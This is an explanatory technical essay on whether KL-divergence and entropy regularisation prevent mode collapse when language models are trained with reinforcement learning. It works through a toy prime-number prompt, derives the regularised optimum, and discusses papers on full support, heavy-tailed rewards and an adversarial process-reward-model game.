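# Do KL and Entropy Regularisation Prevent Mode Collapse in Policy Optimisation?

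## The claim that regularisation prevents mode collapse

Reinforcement learning scores a program's outputs with a number called the reward and trains the program to produce more of the kinds of output that score higher. Developers apply it to language models late in training, once the models can already write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model, which developers fit to people's judgements of which answer is better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a checker that marks each answer right or wrong, such as a program that checks arithmetic.

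After this training, a model that could answer a question in a dozen acceptable ways often answers it in only one or two. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) traces the term to generative adversarial networks, an older family of generators that sometimes learned to produce only a few of the kinds of example in their data.

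Developers often try to prevent mode collapse with regularisation. They add a term to the training objective that penalises the model for moving away from a fixed reference model, a term that rewards randomness, or both. Some papers claim that such terms provably prevent mode collapse, while others claim to prove that an objective with these same terms produces collapse by design. Much of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means, which is easiest to see in a case small enough to work out by hand.

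### One prompt and five answers

Suppose the prompt is "Name a prime number between 12 and 20", and the model can produce only five outputs, "13", "thirteen", "17", "19" and "15". All but "15" are right. A *policy*, such as a language model, assigns a probability to each possible output given a prompt. The *reference policy*, written $\pi_0$, is the fixed model from which the penalty measures distance, usually the model at the start of reinforcement learning. Suppose it assigns probability 0.4 to "13", 0.1 to "thirteen", 0.2 to "17", 0.1 to "19" and 0.2 to "15". If the reward $R(y)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for "15", the reference policy has an expected reward of 0.8.

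A *mode* is a group of outputs that count as the same answer, method or style. Here "13" and "thirteen" are two outputs but one mode, so the prompt has three correct modes. Modes are harder to identify in real prompts. A geometry problem may have a huge number of correct write-ups but only two or three methods behind them, and people can disagree about which write-ups use the same method. The *support* of a policy is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. A policy has *full support* if this set contains every possible output.

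*Entropy* measures how spread out a policy is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y).$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is 0 for a policy that always gives the same output and peaks at $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ when all five outputs are equally likely.

*KL divergence* measures how far one distribution is from another, and the order of the two matters. The usual penalty is the "reverse" direction,

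$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

which averages over what the trained policy produces. The "forward" direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, averages over what the reference produces. The difference shows up as soon as the trained policy drops an answer. Forward KL becomes infinite, because the reference still produces that answer and the trained policy gives it probability zero. Reverse KL stays finite, because an answer that the trained policy never gives adds nothing to the sum.

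Four policies for the prime-number prompt show how these quantities behave:

| Policy | Probabilities for "13", "thirteen", "17", "19", "15" | Expected reward | Entropy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.471 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "13" | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.916 | infinite |
| Right answers in the reference's proportions | 0.5, 0.125, 0.25, 0.125, 0 | 1 | 1.213 | 0.223 | infinite |
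| Nearly always "13" | 0.996, then 0.001 each | 0.999 | 0.032 | 0.889 | 2.675 |

The training objective puts the pieces together:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \;+\; c\,H(\pi).$$

The *regularisation strength* $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference, and $c$ sets how strongly it rewards randomness. RLHF normally includes the KL term, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the objective with that term and $c = 0$. Older work outside language modelling often uses the entropy bonus and no reference policy.

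The two terms overlap more than they seem to. Expanding the logarithm gives

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_0(y),$$

so a reverse KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus, together with a second part that favours whatever the reference finds likely. If the reference is uniform, that second part is a constant, and penalising KL is the same as paying for entropy.

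### Why reward alone permits collapse

When $\beta$ and $c$ are zero, the objective is just expected reward. In the table, the policy that always says "13" has an expected reward of 1, and so does the policy that spreads its probability over all the right answers. A policy that gave each right answer a probability of one quarter would also score 1. All of these policies are optimal, and expected reward cannot rank them. This is an old fact about reinforcement learning. The thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a problem may have several optimal deterministic policies, each fixed on one way of succeeding.

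Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the best policy for a language model produces only the sequence with the highest reward, or only the tied sequences if several share it. They distinguish this problem from poor exploration and a flawed reward, which people often blame. Perfect exploration would not change the optimum, and even if a perfect reward correctly identified one reply as the best, few people want a model that can say only that. They argue that a full distribution is useful even for translation or summarisation, where one might want just the best output, because it lets developers measure the model's uncertainty and because the single most likely output is often poor.

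Sinha and colleagues go further and argue that reward maximisation actively drives the policy towards collapse. They study gradient ascent on the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The push on each outcome's logit is its advantage (its reward minus the policy's current average) multiplied by its current probability. Under the reference policy above, every right answer has an advantage of 0.2, but the push on "13" is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and the push on "19" is only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the gap between two equally good answers widens. They describe this effect as independent of any entropy or KL term. That is too strong, because they derive the equation from expected reward alone and acknowledge elsewhere that a KL term opposes the pressure and can prevent degeneration if developers tune it carefully.

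Regularisation breaks the tie. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no entropy bonus, always saying "13" scores 1 − 0.0916, or about 0.908, while spreading over the right answers in the reference's proportions scores about 0.978. An entropy bonus with no KL penalty also favours the spread-out policy. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* observes that the optimum in the maximum-entropy framework gives equal probability to two actions with the same expected return. So the intuition behind the claim is sound up to a point, since regularisation makes spreading over several right answers score higher than always giving one.

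### Two meanings of "collapse"

In the strict sense, mode collapse is *loss of support*, where some outputs have a probability of exactly zero. In the practical sense, it is *concentration*, where a few outputs or modes hold nearly all the probability, whether or not any others have zero probability.

Neither implies the other. The policy that outputs "13" with probability 0.996 has full support, so it has not collapsed in the strict sense, but a user who asked a hundred times would most likely see "13" nearly every time and could easily never see "19". Conversely, the policy that spreads over the right answers has lost support because it never outputs the wrong answer "15", which is not a failure. A policy could also drop "thirteen" altogether and still cover every correct mode.

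A proof about one sense of "mode collapse" therefore does not establish anything about the other without a further argument about sizes. Papers in this area do not always specify which sense they mean.

### How the claim grew from a remark into a theorem

The claim about entropy is older than the one about KL. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced the training algorithm A3C, reports that adding the policy's entropy to the objective improved exploration by discouraging early convergence on suboptimal deterministic policies. This claim is only about the course of training, and it leaves open whether a policy that has found several good solutions will keep using all of them.

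The KL half entered language modelling with RLHF. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. They gave the KL term several jobs. It plays the role of an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is still valid, and in the style tasks it keeps the text coherent and on topic, since the human judges rated only style. They also wrote down the policy that maximises the penalised objective,

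$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big),$$

now often called the Gibbs optimum. Ziegler and colleagues used it as a yardstick for how much reward their training runs had left unclaimed. They drew no conclusion from it about diversity.

A year later, a largely overlapping team at OpenAI made the link to collapse explicit in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and listed two purposes for the KL term. The first was to act as an entropy bonus, encouraging the policy to explore and "deterring it from collapsing to ...". The second was again to keep outputs close to those that the reward model had seen. They offered the remark about collapse as a reason for a design choice, without proof. The paper's main results could not have tested it either, because for the final human evaluations they sampled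 at temperature zero, where a model returns its most likely continuation at each step. Judges therefore saw only one summary per post and could not tell how many others the model could have written.

Korbak and colleagues then treated the reference model as a prior belief about what text should look like and the exponentiated reward as evidence. The posterior given by Bayes' rule is exactly the Gibbs optimum. Maximising the penalised objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from the policy to this posterior, a standard approximation technique called variational inference. On this reading, the KL term changes the goal from finding the best sequence to matching a whole distribution, and they say this explains why RLHF can maintain the fluency and diversity of the original model.

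Korbak and colleagues support their Bayesian reading by comparing two methods with KL-penalised reward maximisation. Reward maximisation without a KL term degenerates, while generative distributional control, which minimises a KL divergence to a target but is not reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. This supports the view that distribution matching is responsible for the benefit. We can infer less from it about diversity in any particular run, because a posterior can be broad or narrow depending on the strength of the evidence, which $\beta$ sets here. Korbak and colleagues also warn that a given model may be unable to represent the posterior.

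Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) published an explicit theorem in November 2025, in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train two language models against each other, one inserting errors into mathematical reasoning and the other catching them. Both models have a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. In an appendix titled "KL and entropy regularization prevent mode collapse", they show that if the reference policy has full support, so does the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. From this they conclude, in a corollary named "Avoidance of Mode Collapse", that the error-writing model cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution. They then concede in a remark that as $\beta$ goes to zero, the optimum concentrates near the outputs with the highest payoff, though it keeps full support.

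The wording had grown stronger over nine years, from "discouraging" to "deterring" to "cannot". Theorems of this kind continue to appear. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies a form of GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that scores each sampled answer against the others in its group. In this setting, the majority answer stands in for the correct one, which risks teaching the model to agree with itself. The paper proposes removing both the reward signal and the KL penalty from the tokens of the final answer, and a theorem states that this prevents "global mode collapse". Part of the proof is a lemma that forcing agreement by collapsing the reasoning incurs a KL penalty that grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. This argument is different in kind from the full-support theorem because it relies on penalising collapse, and whether the penalty deters collapse depends on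 what the policy gains from collapsing.

Not everyone says the KL term is there to prevent mode collapse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* justifies it as a way to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. In October 2025, a month before the theorem of Juneja and colleagues appeared, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) published the opposite conclusion in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

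Juneja and colleagues argue that KL regularisation towards a full-support reference prevents mode collapse, because the optimal policy gives every output a probability above zero. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective itself causes collapse under common settings, such as a small $\beta$ or equal rewards for all correct answers, because the optimal policy then tends to put its mass on a single high-reward region.

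Both papers start from the same Gibbs formula and so agree on the optimum, but they apply different standards to it. The corollary on avoiding collapse requires only non-zero probabilities, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues informally define a solution as multimodal only if all high-reward samples have a high probability. The policy that outputs "13" 996 times in a thousand therefore satisfies the corollary but is not multimodal under GX-Chen and colleagues' definition.

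## When the regularised optimum has full support

The short derivation of the Gibbs formula shows why the probabilities are non-zero and what would make them zero.

### Deriving the optimum

Take one prompt with a finite set of possible outputs, and leave out the entropy bonus for now. The problem is to find the distribution that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

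Juneja and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to enforce that the probabilities sum to one. They set the derivative for each output to zero,

$$R(y) - \beta\log\pi(y) + \beta\log\pi_0(y) - \lambda = 0,$$

and solve for $\pi(y)$, which gives $\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)$. (The derivative should also contain a constant $-\beta$, which they omit. The slip is harmless because $\lambda$ absorbs it.)

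This calculation does not use the constraint that probabilities cannot be negative, so it does not by itself rule out a maximum on the boundary, where some output has probability zero. A full-support theorem has to exclude that case. Juneja and colleagues note that the objective is strictly concave, which is enough to exclude it, but they do not spell out why. A concave function that is flat at an interior point cannot be higher anywhere else, including on the boundary. A different argument avoids calculus.

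Define the normaliser $Z$ and the candidate $\pi^*$ by

$$Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)}{Z}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $R(y) = \beta\log Z + \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)$. Substitute this for $R(y)$ in the objective and the reference policy cancels, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

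The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). So $\pi^*$ scores higher than every other distribution, including every distribution that gives some outputs zero probability. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the formula this way. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the same identity for countably infinite sets of outputs, provided the reward has an upper bound.

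The full-support theorem now follows. If $\pi_0(y) > 0$, then $\pi^*(y)$ is the product of two positive numbers divided by a third, so it is also positive.

For the prime-number prompt, with $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum assigns probability 0.484 to "13", 0.242 to "17", 0.121 each to "thirteen" and "19", and 0.033 to the wrong answer "15". It scores 0.905. The policy that gives only the right answers, in the reference's proportions, scores 0.888, and the policy that always answers "13" scores 0.542. By the identity, each policy's shortfall from 0.905 is half the KL divergence from that policy to $\pi^*$.

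### What the entropy bonus adds

Juneja and colleagues train with both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, but their lemma covers only the KL penalty. Extending it is easy. Collecting the entropy terms of the full objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\big[R(y) + \beta\log\pi_0(y)\big] + (\beta + c)\,H(\pi),$$

and the same substitution, with $\beta + c$ in place of $\beta$, shows that the unique maximiser is

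$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\beta/(\beta+c)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(y)}{\beta+c}\Big).$$

The bonus weakens the effect of the reward, because $\beta + c$ divides $R$, and flattens the reference, because the exponent on $\pi_0$ is less than one. If $\beta = c$, the exponent is one half, so when two answers have equal reward and one is four times as likely as the other under the reference, it is only twice as likely under the optimum. Juneja and colleagues set both weights to 0.01. For a fixed opponent, their error-writing model therefore has an optimum proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_0}\,\exp(R/0.02)$, rather than $\pi_0\exp(R/0.01)$ as in the lemma.

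The formula also covers a negative entropy bonus. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) splits the reverse KL penalty into its entropy and cross-entropy parts and puts a separate weight $\alpha$ on the entropy. In the notation used here, $\alpha = 1 + c/\beta$. The paper sets $\alpha$ below one to reduce entropy, which makes $c$ negative and the exponent on the reference, $1/\alpha$, greater than one. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the same Gibbs' inequality argument to derive the optimum for an entropy bonus with no KL penalty, and that optimum does not depend on the reference.

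The table compares these cases on the prime-number prompt. All of them have $\beta + c = 0.5$, so the reward has the same weight in each.

| Weights | "13" | "thirteen" | "17" | "19" | "15" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, for comparison | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Entropy only ($\beta=0$, $c=0.5$) | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.033 |
| Both ($\beta=0.25$, $c=0.25$) | 0.357 | 0.178 | 0.252 | 0.178 | 0.034 |
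| KL only ($\beta=0.5$, $c=0$) | 0.484 | 0.121 | 0.242 | 0.121 | 0.033 |
| Negative bonus ($\beta=1$, $c=-0.5$) | 0.710 | 0.044 | 0.177 | 0.044 | 0.024 |

Every optimum in the table has full support, including the last one, whose objective penalises entropy. The theorem requires only that $\beta + c > 0$ and $\beta \ge 0$, so it guarantees full support both for objectives that spread probability out and for those that concentrate it.

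Entropy also depends only on the probabilities of individual outputs, regardless of which mode they belong to. Moving from the KL penalty alone to both terms raises "thirteen" exactly as much as "19", although "thirteen" is just another way of writing an answer the policy already favours. Flattening helps every output that is unlikely under the reference, and for a language model that includes a vast number of garbled strings. If a good sentence is a hundred million times as likely as some garbled one under the reference, equal weights on the KL and entropy terms cut that ratio to ten thousand before the reward has any effect.

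### A reference with gaps and rewards without limits

The optimal policy multiplies each output's reference probability by a positive number, so it has the same support as the reference. An output with $\pi_0(y) = 0$ stays at zero whatever its reward, because any policy that produced it would have an infinite reverse KL divergence from the reference.

Developers can easily create such zeros by accident. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A common sampling setting called top-p truncation keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$, then sets the rest to zero. If each of the five answers is a single token and $p = 0.8$, truncation keeps "13", "17" and "15" and rescales them to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A KL penalty towards this truncated reference rules out "19" at every value of $\beta$, so the optimum loses a correct mode and keeps the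 wrong answer, "15". A grammar mask, which blocks tokens that do not fit a required format, also creates zeros. If the format requires digits, the mask removes "thirteen", but this is harmless here because "13" belongs to the same mode.

The full-support assumption applies to the reference distribution in the KL term. If developers truncate only when sampling and compute the penalty from the untruncated reference, the theoretical optimum still has full support.

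Researchers usually state the condition explicitly. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) requires the reference to lie in the interior of the probability simplex, so that every output has positive probability. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, assume that all distributions are strictly positive on their support. Taken literally, this assumption holds for every distribution by definition, and it yields only the weaker conclusion that the optimum and the reference have the same support.

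The rewards must also be finite, and the way RLHF obtains them can violate this condition. Developers usually fit rewards to human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is $\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where people always prefer $y$ to $y'$. To fit this preference, the model has to produce a probability of exactly 1, which $\sigma$ reaches only when the gap between the rewards is infinite. The Gibbs formula then gives $y'$ a probability of zero, however large $\beta$ is.

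People rarely agree so completely, but a small dataset can make it look as if they do. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 0.8 that is estimated as 1 from a handful of comparisons. The chance that three independent comparisons all favour the preferred output is $0.8^3$, or about one half. A dataset that covers a huge space of outputs with a few comparisons each will therefore contain many apparently unanimous preferences.

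In practice, a separately trained reward model offers some protection. Azar and colleagues observe that such models underfit when the recorded preferences are all 0 or 1, so the reward gaps they learn stay finite. They argue that this underfitting is crucial for keeping the final policy close to the reference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) loses this protection because it fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The implied gap is still finite at every step of a DPO run, but for a pair with a unanimous preference, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

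Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the preference probability as the reward, which therefore cannot exceed 1. Suppose the reference gives two outputs equal probability and people always prefer the first. If each output is compared with one drawn from the reference, and an output beats itself half the time, the first has a reward of 0.75 and the second 0.25. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum gives the second output a probability of 0.27, compared with zero under Bradley-Terry.

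### Infinitely many outputs

$Z$ is a finite sum when there are finitely many outputs and every reward is finite. If there are infinitely many outputs, $Z$ can diverge even though every reward is finite, and then no optimum exists.

Suppose, for example, that there is one output of each length $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, with probability $2^{-n}$ under the reference and reward $n^2$. The terms of $Z$ are $2^{-n}e^{n^2/\beta}$, which grow without limit for every $\beta$. Now take a policy that follows the reference except that, one time in a million, it writes the output of length 10,000. That output's reward is 100 million, so this adds about 100 to the expected reward, while the KL divergence from the reference is at most 0.007. Longer outputs, chosen even more rarely, can add more reward with a smaller divergence, so the objective has no maximum.

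Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this in general for heavy-tailed rewards, meaning rewards whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. If the reference policy's reward has a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some policy has an expected reward above $M$ and a KL divergence below $\varepsilon$. The proof raises the probability of getting a reward above $t$ to about $c/t$, where $c$ is a constant (unrelated to the entropy weight). This adds roughly $c$ to the mean, and because extreme rewards are not very rare under a heavy tail, the KL divergence from the reference shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. The paper focuses on output quality, since a policy can collect this reward purely from errors in the reward model while being no more useful than the reference. The result also implies that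 the penalised objective is unbounded and the Gibbs formula has no finite $Z$.

Even if the reward has a lighter tail, there may be no optimum when $\beta$ is too small. If the reward in the example is $n$ instead of $n^2$, $Z$ is a geometric series that converges only if $e^{1/\beta} < 2$, which means $\beta$ must be above about 1.44. Below that value there is again no optimum.

Real language models have a finite vocabulary and a maximum output length, so they have finitely many possible outputs. Kwa and colleagues note that a reward over a finite set is bounded and therefore cannot be heavy-tailed in the technical sense, though it may still behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters. The optimum then exists and has full support, but this may not prevent collapse in practice. In the example with reward $n^2$, if the length is capped at 10,000 and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum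 gives every length a non-zero probability but produces the longest output almost every time.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the Pythia rewards looked roughly normal and the Starling results were ambiguous. On 16,000 strings written by a Llama chat model, which is the more relevant test, Starling's rewards also looked roughly normal. They then searched for strings with extreme rewards. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but gain only about 0.02 in expected reward. They found no evidence of the problem in these two models, though both are small by current standards. The problem cannot arise in RLVR, where the reward is 0 or 1.

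### Regularisation, free choice and exact maximisation

Without regularisation, the optimum does not have full support whenever outputs differ in reward. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) defines an optimal policy as one that gives positive probability only to the best actions. For the prime-number prompt, such a policy gives "15" probability zero.

Xu mainly studies stability. Without regularisation, a tiny change in the rewards can change the optimal policy abruptly. If the reward for "19" increases by 0.001, the only optimal policy is the one that always outputs "19". Xu proves that entropy regularisation makes the optimal policy change smoothly with the reward. The KL penalty has the same effect here. At $\beta = 0.5$, the extra 0.001 raises the probability of "19" from 0.1209 to 0.1211.

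As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches a limit. Dymetman shows that with right-or-wrong rewards this limit is the *filtered model*, which is the reference policy conditioned on the output being correct. In the running example, the filtered model spreads its probability over the right answers in the reference's proportions. It lacks full support, even though the optimum has full support at every $\beta$ above zero. The KL divergence from the filtered model to the Gibbs optimum therefore falls to zero as $\beta$ shrinks, but the divergence from the Gibbs optimum to the filtered model is infinite at every $\beta$ above zero, because the Gibbs optimum still sometimes outputs the wrong answer "15".

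The theorem assumes that the developer can choose any distribution, because the identity compares $\pi^*$ with all of them. *Direct Preference Optimization* makes this explicit by deriving the formula for "a general non-parametric policy class". The conclusion can fail if the choice is restricted, for instance to deterministic policies. A policy that always gives output $y$ scores $R(y) + \beta\log\pi_0(y)$, and the best of these always outputs "13". It assigns zero probability to the other four outputs, even though the penalty is in place and the reference has full support. Dymetman's version of the identity also covers restricted classes, and shows that the best available policy is the one closest to $\pi^*$ in reverse KL. But reverse KL is finite for policies that drop outputs, so the closest policy can still assign some outputs zero probability. Neural networks also restrict the choice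 of policy, though less crudely.

The theorem is also only about the exact maximum. The identity gives the price of a near miss. Take any set of outputs $A$, remove it from the optimum, and rescale the rest. The score falls by exactly

$$-\beta\log\big(1-\pi^*(A)\big).$$

At $\beta = 0.01$ the optimum gives "19" a probability of about 0.125, so a policy that never outputs "19" scores only 0.0013 below the maximum. A training run that stops within 0.0013 of the maximum could have lost an entire correct mode, and we could not tell from the score alone. Nicolicioiu and colleagues remark that developers rarely train models to convergence and do not always include an explicit KL penalty, and they conclude that the policy typically stays close to where it started. That may well be true, but if so, it stays close because of the starting point and the length of training, not because of the theorem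 about the optimum.

The analysis so far assumes that the reward stays fixed while the policy changes. Nicolicioiu and colleagues study a case where it doesn't: self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher. The teacher is given one of the model's correct answers as a demonstration and gives more weight to answers that resemble it. Their toy problem has 100 possible actions divided into four quarters, two of which contain only rewarded actions. GRPO, with its fixed reward, kept both rewarded regions at every $\beta$ above zero. Self-distillation settled into the region that the starting policy slightly favoured, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. That region produced more of the demonstrations, which made the teacher favour it further, so the training signal shifted along with the policy.

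### Which regularisers rule out zeros

Reverse KL stays finite when a policy gives an output zero probability, but the exact optimum never does this. The reason is the slope of the penalty as the probability approaches zero, which also determines which other regularisers give the same guarantee.

Suppose that a policy gives output $y$ zero probability and output $x$ positive probability, and move a small amount $\varepsilon$ from $x$ to $y$. The expected reward falls by at most $\varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the highest reward minus the lowest. With Shannon entropy, the contribution of $y$ rises from zero to $-\varepsilon\log\varepsilon$, which is $\varepsilon$ multiplied by a factor that grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the gain in entropy must exceed the loss in reward, so a policy that gives any output zero probability cannot be the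 optimum.

The argument works for any regulariser whose slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. This includes Shannon entropy and both directions of KL divergence from a full-support reference. If the slope stays finite, a large enough gap in reward outweighs the regulariser's gain from raising a probability above zero, so that probability can be exactly zero at the optimum.

Quadratic Tsallis entropy, $\tfrac12\big(1 - \sum_y\pi(y)^2\big)$, is the standard example. Like Shannon entropy, it is zero for a policy that always gives the same output and greatest for a uniform one. Suppose three outputs have rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, the regularisation strength is 0.5, and the policy always gives the first output. Moving 0.01 of its probability to the third output lowers the expected reward by 0.01. The Shannon bonus rises by 0.028, so the move improves the score, but the quadratic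 bonus rises by only 0.005. Smaller moves don't help in the quadratic case either, because the bonus rises by at most half of the lost reward.

The Lagrangian recipe goes wrong in the quadratic case. Setting the derivatives to zero and ignoring the ban on negative probabilities gives $(1.33, 0.33, -0.67)$. The correct solution, called sparsemax in machine learning, divides each reward by the regularisation strength, subtracts a common threshold, and replaces negative values with zero. Dividing $(1, 0.5, 0)$ by 0.5 gives $(2, 1, 0)$, and the threshold that makes the results sum to one is 1, so the optimum is $(1, 0, 0)$. Without the factor of one half in the definition, the optimum would be $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$, which still contains a zero.

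A chi-squared penalty behaves in a similar way. It measures the distance from the reference by

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \frac{\big(\pi(y)-\pi_0(y)\big)^2}{\pi_0(y)},$$

whose slope is finite when $\pi(y)$ is zero. The next table gives the optimum for the same three rewards and the same strength, with a uniform reference wherever the regulariser needs one.

| Regulariser | Slope near zero | Optimum for rewards 1, 0.5, 0 |
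|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy, or reverse KL | infinite | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.647, 0.220, 0.133 |
| Half the chi-squared divergence | finite | 0.667, 0.333, 0 |
| Quadratic Tsallis entropy | finite | 1, 0, 0 |

The quadratic and chi-squared regularisers have finite slopes, but their optima also have full support if the regularisation strength is large compared with the reward range. An infinite slope guarantees full support at every strength above zero.

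The table is not a ranking by diversity. The chi-squared optimum gives the second-best output a third of the probability, more than either direction of KL does, and gives the worst output none. On the prime-number prompt, regularising with half the chi-squared divergence at any strength up to 0.8 produces exactly the filtered model, which fails the full-support standard only because it never outputs "15".

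### Softmax policies have full support anyway

No ordinary language model could represent that chi-squared optimum exactly. At each step the model computes a logit $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$\pi(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

An exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so every token has some probability at every step. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a finite product of positive numbers is positive. A token whose logit is 30 below the highest has a probability of no more than about $10^{-13}$, and an output made of 200 such tokens has one of about $10^{-2600}$ or less. That output still belongs to the support. (Computers do round. In 32-bit arithmetic $e^x$ becomes zero once $x$ falls below about $-104$, so a program may report a zero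 where the exact value is positive.)

Regularisation does change where the optimum lies. If the developer rewards only correctness on the prime-number prompt, no finite logits achieve the maximum expected reward of 1, since "15" always keeps some probability. Training can raise the expected reward indefinitely by widening the gap between the logits of the right answers and that of "15". With a KL penalty at $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum has finite logits, with "13" about 2.7 above "15", and the model can reach it, at least when it can set each logit freely.

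But any softmax policy with finite logits has full support at every step of training, even with $\beta$ and $c$ both set to zero, so the penalty is not what makes the probabilities non-zero. This applies to the error-writing model that Juneja and colleagues built on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Their corollary on avoiding mode collapse is about this model, which could not have lost support with finite logits, even without the penalty.

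## Full support in games between two learning policies

The full-support theorem assumes a fixed reward. Juneja and colleagues apply it to a game in which each player's reward depends on the other player, which is also learning. They claim that the game has exactly one equilibrium in which both players keep full support, and that suitable algorithms converge to it quickly. The full-support claim holds in games, but their proofs do not establish uniqueness or fast convergence.

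### A generator of errors and a model that looks for them

A *process reward model* evaluates each step of a solution, whereas an ordinary reward model evaluates only the whole answer. Training one requires examples of wrong steps, and hand-labelled examples are expensive. Juneja and colleagues get wrong steps from an opponent, a language model called the generator, which rewrites a correct step from a worked solution. The reward model takes the question, the solution so far and the rewritten step, and classifies the step as correct or incorrect. An automatic oracle then determines whether the step is actually correct by comparing it with the original, using symbolic algebra, numerical evaluation and similar tests.

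| Rewritten step | Verdict | Generator's payoff | Reward model's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "correct" | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | "incorrect" | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Correct | "correct" | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct | "incorrect" | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The generator does best when it writes a wrong step that passes as correct, and worst when it fails to introduce an error. The reward model does best when it judges the step correctly. The last column is not constant, so this is a *general-sum* game, unlike a constant-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

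Each player also has its own KL penalty and entropy bonus. If $U_G$ and $U_R$ are the expected payoffs from the table, the players maximise

$$U'_G = U_G(\pi_G,\pi_R) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_G\,\|\,\pi_{G,0}) + c\,H(\pi_G),$$
$$U'_R = U_R(\pi_G,\pi_R) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_R\,\|\,\pi_{R,0}) + c\,H(\pi_R),$$

where $\pi_{G,0}$ and $\pi_{R,0}$ are the policies of the two models before this training.

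Mode collapse in the generator would harm the reward model. Juneja and colleagues show how the generator's errors changed on one problem about rolling a die. After 500 training steps, it miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it did every calculation correctly but took a plain average of two probabilities where it needed a weighted one. If the generator had only miscounted, the reward model could have learned to catch miscounts and scored perfectly against the generator without being trained on the averaging error. In a summary for lay readers, Juneja and colleagues say that one reason to use an opponent is that a checker shown only the same set of errors will often miss unfamiliar ones.

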